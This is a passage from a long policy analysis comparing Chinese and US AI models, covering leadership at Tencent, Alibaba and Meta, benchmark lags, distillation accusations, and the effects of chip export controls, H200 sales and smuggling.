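Yao's leadership and Tencent's larger compute budget were not independent. Cheng reports that a Hunyuan researcher told the Chinese business site 36Kr that Yao had repeatedly pressed Tencent's executives for more compute. He also concentrated existing compute on language models, apparently at the expense of research on understanding images. If Tencent would have given a less persuasive leader fewer chips, some of the benefit of the larger budget is an effect of leadership. Where the extra compute came from hardly matters for Tencent, but it matters a lot for export controls, because moving chips from one Tencent team to another adds nothing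 to China's supply, whereas renting B200s in Japan does.

Compute probably explains much of the step from Hy3 to Hy4, and organisation probably explains much of what followed. Yao's team thinks both need more work. In November it said that the next model would be much larger and that Hy4 still needed better post-training, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). When a user asked whether the team could reach the frontier despite the chip restrictions, it said it was getting the most out of what it had.

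### Alibaba after Lin Junyang

Alibaba, by contrast, reportedly lost a research leader in March 2026, when Lin Junyang left. As technical lead, he had made Qwen one of the world's most widely used families of open models. Alibaba still had the same data centres. If one research leader were decisive, Qwen should have started to decline.

Alibaba kept releasing Qwen models, including Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison (2026) called "a truly astonishing model" in August. Willison reported that it had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It has 27 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has 753 billion and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion. The difference in computation between the Qwen and DeepSeek models is much smaller, because DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters on each word. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all of its parameters, like earlier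 Qwen models of that size, it needs a little over half as much computation per word as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Alibaba's most advanced models are less impressive. In late April, none of its models was among the top three open models on the Artificial Analysis index, and in November none ranked ahead of Tencent's on Agent Arena. Qwen 3.8 Max passed none of Surge AI's tax tasks, but neither did Kimi K3. Lin's departure is hard to blame for this, because Alibaba already faced strong rivals and a shortage of research compute while he was there.

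Five months is also a short time. The August model came from a team that Lin had built, and probably used data and training code from his period. A company can rely on such work for a while and run into trouble only when it has to choose a new direction. So far, the case suggests that a well-organised team can continue for at least a few months without its leader. It does not support the view that everything depends on one leader, but Liang's worry at DeepSeek was about losing the whole core team.

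### Meta's chips and Meta's researchers

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had trouble with its AI models in 2025 despite having plenty of chips. In January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would end the year with more than 1.3 million AI chips. If each were as powerful as an H100, that would be nearly half of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. In April Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed developers, and it then delayed the largest model in the series. It also faced criticism for submitting a specially tuned version to a public ranking.

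Meta responded by recruiting research leaders on a scale no Chinese company has matched. In June it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. Over the summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and made Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, the group's chief scientist. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

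Meta has recovered a good deal since then. On Surge AI's tax test, its newer Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of attempts. Three of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher, the best at 10.8%, while OpenAI's best model scored 4.8% and Google's 3.2%. But this is one narrow test, and in late November Gul still described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta seems to be close behind the leaders but not clearly back among them.

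Llama 4 shows that abundant compute is not enough for frontier progress. Meta's later recovery fits the leadership explanation, but besides replacing its leaders, Meta hired dozens of experienced researchers, which increased its talent depth, and kept adding chips.

Tencent and Meta had both fallen behind with large staffs, and both then hired leaders from OpenAI and rebuilt their research groups. Within about a year, Tencent had caught up with the best Chinese companies and Meta was near the best American ones. On the tax test, Meta's Muse Wonder passed 6% of attempts and Tencent's Hy4 preview passed 1.6%, as one would expect if good leaders achieve more with more chips. But Meta also hired many more people, started six months earlier, and could recruit from laboratories in its own region.

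### What company comparisons can establish

Four or five companies are too few for other differences between them to average out. In most of these cases, the leader, staff, budget and organisation changed within months of each other. Companies also tend to replace leaders after bad results, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. Llama 4's poor results may have been partly bad luck, in which case Meta's next model would have looked like a recovery under the old leadership too.

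A more basic problem is that companies in China share many of the conditions that might hold the country back, so comparing them can't show how much those conditions matter. During a drought, skill will explain most of the differences between farms in a region, but the drought may still be why the region grows less than a neighbour where it rained. Similarly, leadership could explain why DeepSeek does as well as ByteDance, while export controls explain why both trail OpenAI.

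Comparing Chinese companies with one another would also fail to reveal a lack of people able to set new directions if every company lacked them. Yao's appointment is only a partial exception, because he has so far mostly applied what American laboratories already knew.

The cases are therefore much better evidence about which Chinese company will do well than about why China is behind. They count against the claim that a company's total stock of chips determines its results, and support the weaker claim that leaders can waste compute or use it well. A stronger test would track leaders who left for reasons unrelated to their company's performance, and compare how much compute each team had before and after the departure. Companies don't publish those figures.

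## The performance gap between Chinese and US models

The gap between the best Chinese and American models, and how it has changed, is better evidence of why China trails than comparisons between Chinese companies. Because the chip rules took effect on known dates, changes in the gap also provide a rough test of whether the rules have slowed China down.

### From test scores to months

Analysts express the gap in months by looking up when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

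Epoch AI's capability index combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored slightly lower, at 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days after GPT-5.1, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind US models when it came out.

The gap in points provides a check on the lag in time. The best American model on that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about six points more. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a six-point rise takes about five months.

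The result is imprecise and depends on when the lag is measured. At the bottom of Epoch AI's error range, Kimi K2.6 would score 148.4 and be at least eight months behind, though part of the error probably affects all models alike. The lag also grows every day until a better Chinese model is released. If none had appeared before 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the lag would have grown to nearly eight months by that date.

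Kimi K3 scored 158 on the index, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). An American model had reached that level in March or April, depending on the version of the index, so Kimi K3 cut the lag to three or four months.

### The gap since 2023

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. US models set every record on the index in that period.

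The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests of AI models. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

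CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it committed to a set of tests before seeing the results. Its later estimate of the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in hacking skills between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

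| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | Comparable US model | Lag at release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months | Epoch AI's index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5.5, March or April 2026 | 3–4 months | Epoch AI's index |
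| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months | AISI, hacking only |

Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. In early December, China was about six months behind the US in hacking, assuming no Chinese model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by then.

### Why estimates range from weeks to more than a year

Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, while Liang Wenfeng, in leaked remarks from two months earlier, put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind. The estimates are for different companies, but the size of the gap also depends heavily on which tests are used.

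On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It scored 97% on one set of contest maths problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but 46% on an unpublished set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. School maths contests have become too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one of them, but scored only 42% on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but this is much harder with a test they have never seen.

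A model's apparent lead or lag can depend on the test. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first for web-page coding in a user vote, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was far behind the leaders on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert maths problems, where it solved about 39%.

A gap that looks trivial as a percentage can represent months of progress. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A similar calculation puts Kimi K2.6 only 4% behind on Epoch AI's index, but that gap represented five months of progress.

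Estimates of the gap also depend on whether they count models that the public cannot use. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 trailed only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It seemed about five weeks behind when measured from Fable 5's release. The lag was about three months when measured from the spring, by which time Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, and given it only to selected organisations. Chinese companies may also hold back models, but the usual comparisons leave out such models from both countries.

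The gap tends to be larger on long tasks than on short questions. British and American government testers asked models to carry out a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so it had the necessary skills but could not use them reliably. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 72% of attempts, whereas one that gets each step right 95% of the time would do so in 19%.

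Broad sets of tests that include unpublished ones are the best guide to general ability. On these tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best US models at release.

### What the chip controls predict

Chip controls should widen the gap if they make China's compute grow more slowly than America's. If a Chinese developer's compute stopped growing, it could fall up to one month further behind every month. If its compute grew as fast as its rivals' from a lower base, the lag would stay about the same. Controls that let some chips through could therefore keep China behind without widening the gap.

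US export controls were also unlikely to have a large effect on the gap before 2025, because Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and such chips remain useful for years. DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on H800s.

Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023, so it has no baseline from before the first export controls of October 2022. It does cover the month before the US tightened them in 2023. The first three gaps in the table are SCSP's readings from Epoch AI's chart. The last column shows how long the frontier takes to rise by the size of each gap at 14 points a year, a pace that does not apply to 2023.

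| Date | US lead in index points | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 | – |
| January 2025 | 3 | 3 months |
| November 2025 | 9 | 8 months |
| April 2026 | 6 | 5 months |
| July 2026 | 5 | 4 months |

The gap shrank by 23 points in the 16 months after September 2023. Chinese companies had only just begun serious work on language models and still had their H800s, so this does not show that the tighter rules failed. The gap then tripled by November 2025, about when a delayed effect should have appeared. But it narrowed again in 2026, before the first H200s reached mainland China in August. Chinese developers must have found more compute elsewhere, used their existing compute more efficiently, or copied more. One strong release can move the gap by several points, so these changes are weak evidence in either direction.

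Epoch AI found that the frontier began to advance almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a Chinese developer had to speed up just as much to stay six months behind. The pace of Chinese progress in 2026 surprised some analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

None of this shows how large the gap would be without the controls. If the controls have made the difference in compute two to three times as large, as the chip counts roughly suggest, that equals six to nine months of growth in frontier training runs. This could explain the whole lag, but the true effect is probably smaller because newer methods shorten the delay.

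The rental rule of November 2026 may be a better test. Moonshot trains its models on chips it rents abroad. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If each new Kimi model is four months behind US models on release, Moonshot's average lag would be seven months with six months between releases, and ten months with a year between them. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gaps between releases, but many rent chips abroad too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

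### How developers with a tenth of the compute stay close

At the growth rate McGuire gives for frontier training runs, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be about 19 months behind if it trains no more efficiently than the leaders did at that scale. Chinese developers are much less far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, and guesses that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, nearly matching the 150 GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier.

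The difference between American developers can be even larger. xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models are inefficient for their size.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks which of the followers' methods help them more than they help the leaders. If both sides gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

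**Efficient methods.** Developers with few chips look for ways to save compute, as DeepSeek did by redesigning the attention mechanism. They may also take more risks, since they lose less than a leader would if a training run fails. But leaders have more compute for experiments and can afford the most expensive researchers. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute find better methods faster, noting that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models and the rules for scaling them up.

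Even when a company publishes few details about a new method, its rivals learn that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for o1.

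A company that hires someone from a leading laboratory can skip many experiments, because the new hire knows which approaches failed there. Tencent and ByteDance have both hired research leaders with this experience. Epoch AI thinks the advantage is limited, because researchers move in both directions and the leading laboratories pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

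Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers could keep up, because only followers have a stronger model to copy.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation can be cheap because a developer can use the same answer many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them.

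When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller Qwen models, some abilities transferred well and others did not. The table gives the Qwen models' scores on MATH, a set of contest problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per word | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
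| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's skill at contest maths, but it lost more than half of R1's score on science, which requires more knowledge. Someone who tested it only on maths would greatly overestimate its overall ability. Distillation may be one reason Chinese models do better on popular benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks.

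A distilled model also needs a good base model and usually its own reinforcement learning, both of which take compute and skilled staff. Epoch AI's evidence for a severalfold saving in compute includes Olmo 3, an American open model that beat similar models while using a sixth as much training text. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result.

### The accusations of 2026

In February and June 2026, Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried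 to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

These counts come from the accusers themselves. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has cited distillation in calling for tighter export controls, according to Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

Even if the counts are right, copying Claude explains some companies' progress much better than others'. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. Copying Claude on this scale explains little of DeepSeek's success, though DeepSeek may also have used accounts that Anthropic missed, or other companies' models.

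US officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne. Distillation is legal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them in November about their use of distillation.

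A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since made their models harder to copy, which provides some evidence on who is right. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the new safeguards, one person told Reuters. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. If both accounts are right, restricting distillation can delay a major model, but Chinese developers can partly compensate by distilling other models.

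On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu's own research has made up for some of the help it lost.

### Strong researchers, copying or weak controls

Chinese models lag US models by only four to eight months. A severe talent shortage in China is therefore unlikely, because reproducing a frontier model that quickly takes many skilled people. Distillation makes some of this work easier, but several Chinese companies have built strong models, so the necessary skills are not confined to one exceptional team.

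The small gap is much weaker evidence about senior research leadership, because a follower can learn from the leading lab which ideas work. Suppose nine out of ten promising ideas fail at large scale. The leading lab has to run ten large tests to find one that works, while a follower that learns which one it was can run a single test. The follower needs less compute and less judgement about which ideas to try. China could therefore stay close for years even if it lacked either the chips or the senior researchers needed to take first place.

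The gap also does not show that compute matters little, because Chinese developers use rented and smuggled American chips and copy answers from models that others trained with enormous amounts of compute. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) discuss what would happen if American laboratories deliberately slowed down. They distinguish what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, and a gap in months measures the two together. If American progress paused and China relied mainly on copying, it would soon run out of new advances to copy. If China were held back mainly by chips, it could keep improving as its compute grew, and might take the lead.

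## What the evidence means for US export controls

Chip controls are worth having if they slow Chinese AI enough to outweigh their downsides. That depends partly on whether compute limits China's AI progress. It also depends on how many chips China gets despite the controls, how much American companies lose, and how soon China can make good chips itself.

### The case for tight controls

In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) argues that frontier AI rewards scale, and that larger models, more experiments and more users all require more chips. He grants that China has world-class engineers, plenty of energy and capable companies, but says it has fewer and worse chips, and that the United States and its allies control the supply of better ones. He also expects AI to make armies more precise and governments better at tracking individuals,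 so he thinks it matters a great deal which country leads.

McGuire makes a similar argument and opposes selling China the H200. Feith would go further and close every route to compute, including smuggling, renting it abroad and buying chipmaking machines. He thinks the machines may matter most because, unlike finished chips, they would let China produce its own compute in the future.

Feith's evidence that the controls work is that Chinese executives complain about them and Chinese companies go to great lengths to smuggle chips. This shows that the companies badly want the chips, but smuggling is also a sign that chips are getting past the controls. His lithography example is better evidence. Since 2019, American cooperation with the Netherlands has helped keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei's chips have fallen further behind Nvidia's.

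CSIS expects the controls to have most of their effect later. It thinks China can, for now, assemble clusters as large as the biggest American ones from smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and Huawei's output. By 2030, a single frontier model may take millions of chips, more than these sources could supply. If CSIS is right, the small performance gap of 2026 came too early to show whether the controls have succeeded or failed.

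### Whether controls help Chinese chipmakers

The most common objection is that a ban speeds up the development of China's chip industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) wants to keep advanced chips out of China's military systems but thought that stopping H20 sales went too far, partly for this reason. It notes that TSMC was still making Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance, and that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips.

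An export ban gives Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Their money pays for Huawei's research, and their engineers find faults in its software and write code for its Ascend chips. ByteDance would have much less reason to recruit people with Ascend experience if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable US controls, so Beijing would pursue its own chips anyway. Feith is probably right about Beijing's aims, but this doesn't show that Chinese companies would try as hard without the controls. A better reply is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply because it is short of memory and advanced manufacturing, so extra demand adds little to its output for now. By McGuire's account, SMIC was still at the 7-nanometre generation in late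 2025. TSMC had used that generation for the Ascend 910 six years earlier.

A ban on chips therefore gives China more reason to develop its own, while controls on chipmaking equipment make that harder. The worst combination for the United States would be to ban the chips while China can still buy the equipment. Feith complains of something close to this, because China still buys enormous amounts of equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

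Huang's plan to keep China dependent on American chips also needs Beijing's cooperation. Beijing held most of the H200s at the border, so Chinese chipmakers are now protected from foreign competition by their own government as well as by Washington.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, quantifies the trade-off by comparing two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. Under the tighter one, the United States enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have under each policy than Chinese companies could use, including what they rent.

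| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows weakly | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are right that tighter controls turn weak growth in Chinese chip output into strong growth, the ratio in 2030 would be five to one under either policy. The United States would have a larger lead until then, but afterwards it would face a stronger Chinese chip industry and have less leverage over it. If controls hardly affect Chinese output, the tighter policy leaves China much further behind in 2030.

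ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats the whole disagreement over export controls as one about timelines. Rhodium Group ties it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think this could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, which would make the gap in 2027 matter most. Huang expects more ordinary development, in which Chinese self-reliance in the 2030s would matter more. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which gives some support to those who worry about the next few years.

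### Lost sales and retaliation

ITIF also argues that the American market is too small to support Nvidia's next generation of chips, so the company needs foreign revenue to reinvest. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions of April 2025.

A ban costs Nvidia less when it has other buyers for its chips. In the spring of 2026, customers were booking AI capacity months ahead, so chips that Nvidia could not sell to China would have sold elsewhere. Reports of unsold servers in November suggest that the cost may be rising.

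Feith answers that chip sales are only part of America's position, and that Chinese companies with more Nvidia chips could train better models and sell cloud services abroad, taking business from American cloud and AI companies. McGuire agrees. In December 2025 he knew of no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and he thought a chip shortage was the reason.

American Action Forum, a policy institute, says export controls also impose compliance costs and could lead foreign suppliers to take business from American companies. The risk of losing business is greater for chipmaking machines, where Dutch and Japanese companies compete with American ones, than for AI chips, where most of the leading designers are American.

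China can also retaliate. It processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, and AI hardware needs them. In 2025, after Beijing threatened to retaliate, the Trump administration shelved its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed company. Feith thinks the rule made sense and that shelving it reopened an easy way around the list.

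### Researchers, energy and data

Another objection is that controls cannot hold back a country with so many researchers. Huang has said that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, according to Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*. Futurum, an analyst firm, doubts the exact figure but accepts its rough size, and concludes that no American policy can close the talent gap. This is a weak argument against chip controls, because the United States can still restrict the supply of chips.

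Huang's figure supports looser controls only if researchers can make up for missing chips. After DeepSeek released R1, some people thought it had shown that they can. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes their argument that laboratories no longer need enormous numbers of advanced chips to compete if efficient methods can produce a competitive model. But efficient methods also let a laboratory do more with each additional chip, and American laboratories can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes.

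In *The Weakest Link*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects more broadly to looking only at chips. It argues that energy, data and talent also matter, and that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". It thinks China may be ahead in all three.

- **Energy.** China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States and can direct construction centrally. American data centres still used more in 2024, at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours against about 140.
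- **Data.** American AI companies faced at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data, and Chinese ones about five. China also has over a billion internet users, but American platforms collect data from far more countries.
- **Talent.** China was on course to produce 77,000 science and engineering PhDs in 2025, against roughly 40,000 in the United States. The most accomplished AI researchers still tended to work in America as of 2022.

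Taken literally, the weakest-link argument strengthens the case for chip controls. It assumes that one input cannot replace another (an elasticity of substitution of zero), so only the scarcest input matters. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy and the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. If chips are China's weakest input, adding engineers or power stations would not help until it gets more chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly draws lessons for the United States, such as approving power projects faster and sharing data with allies, which are compatible with tight controls.

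### From a shortage to a policy

Export controls can do more harm than good even if computing power is the main limit on China's AI progress. If a ban blocks a million chips and smugglers supply 800,000 others, China has only 200,000 fewer chips. Even a ban that prevented all smuggling might delay Chinese models by a few weeks and leave the United States without access to rare earths for months. People who agree on how many chips China would lose could still disagree about the ban because they value that delay differently.

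Neither China's strong research talent nor the steady improvement in its models shows that the controls fail. Good researchers may be the people who would get the most out of extra chips, and the models might have improved faster without the controls.

### Selling 600,000 H200s

About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so if both governments allowed all of them into mainland China, they would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 1.8 million of them inside the country. The table also includes a small sale and McGuire's scenario of three million H200s. The last column shows how long the compute in a frontier training run, which grows 4.2-fold a year, takes to grow by the same proportion as China's total would.

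| H200s sold | Addition to all Chinese compute | Addition to compute inside China | Equivalent growth at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4% | 6% | A week or two |
| 600,000 | 21% | 33% | 1.6 months |
| 3 million | 107% | 167% | 6 months |

The 21% could be too high or too low. Adding Huawei's expected 2026 output to the base reduces it to 16%. Feith estimates that smuggled chips provide about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or a third of China's compute, which implies a total of only two million and an increase of 30%. Some buyers would otherwise have bought smuggled chips or rented computing power abroad, so the addition would be smaller. Few would have bought from Huawei, which has no chips to spare.

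How much a laboratory would gain from 21% more compute depends on what limits it. The next table applies the earlier formula, with equal weights, to a laboratory that starts with one-twentieth of its rival's compute.

| View | Assumption about the laboratory | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is the constraint | As many researchers as its rival, who cannot easily replace chips (s = 0.5) | 20% |
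| Talent depth is the constraint | Only one-twentieth of its rival's researchers | 10% |
| Senior leadership is the constraint | As in the top row, but poor choices waste half of its experiments | 20%, mostly from methods that others have proved |
| Researchers can make up for missing chips | As many researchers as its rival, who replace chips easily (s = 2) | 4% |

The sale helps least in the bottom row, which is closest to the view that a country with many researchers can do without American chips. It helps substantially when people are scarce too, because chips are equally scarce in that example. Poor leadership makes the laboratory less productive but does not reduce the percentage gain, because the laboratory wastes the extra chips at the same rate as the old ones.

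The views also lead to different predictions that outsiders could check. If compute is the constraint, Chinese models should improve soon after the chips arrive, on long, difficult tasks as well as familiar tests. If the constraint is the depth of talent, pay for experienced engineers should jump as companies compete for people to use the chips, and more of the chips should be used to serve customers. If leadership is the constraint, Chinese laboratories should reproduce American advances faster but still not make the next advance first.

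At about $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would bring Nvidia $15 billion, and the 25% tariff would bring the US government nearly $4 billion. China would gain at most about as much training compute as the frontier adds in seven weeks. That would not transform the race on any of these views, though buyers could concentrate the chips on a few large training runs. Liang Wenfeng estimated that one American-sized run would take 50,000 GB300s, equal to about 125,000 H200s, so 600,000 H200s could support nearly five such runs at once.

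Allowing the export of three million chips would be a much bigger decision. The gain in research output would range from 17% in the bottom row of the table to 97% in the top row. Six months of growth in training compute is about as long as China's current lag. McGuire calculates that if four Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

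Existing policy should rule out a sale on that scale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which set the terms for H200 licences in January, limits shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers have received. Nvidia would therefore have to ship six million H200s to American customers before it could send three million to China. McGuire's figures imply that Nvidia made only about three million chips of that generation for the whole world in 2024 and 2025.

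### Smuggling and the Commerce Department

Limits on legal chip sales achieve less if the same chips are smuggled in. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) look for smuggling in trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

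Much of this could be ordinary, legal servers, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight Blackwell chips, they would add 550,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as the H200s in Hong Kong.

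SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the efficiency of the Colossus 2 data centre, this would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled through 2025. The two estimates may not conflict, because the SemiAnalysis figure is more recent and older chips provide less compute per watt.

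Critics accuse the Commerce Department of enforcing its rules half-heartedly. Feith told the Senate in June that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on track to be the fewest in a decade. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List.

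The rules for Chinese subsidiaries abroad are also disputed. Feith thinks these subsidiaries could buy Blackwells for months because the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without replacing it. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that companies with Chinese parents had needed licences all along, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. If BIS is right, some past sales may have been illegal.

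People who want to sell China more chips should also want better enforcement. Rhodium Group considers it necessary under both of its policies, since a licence gives Washington little influence over a buyer who can get the same chips from a smuggler.

### Limits on rented chips

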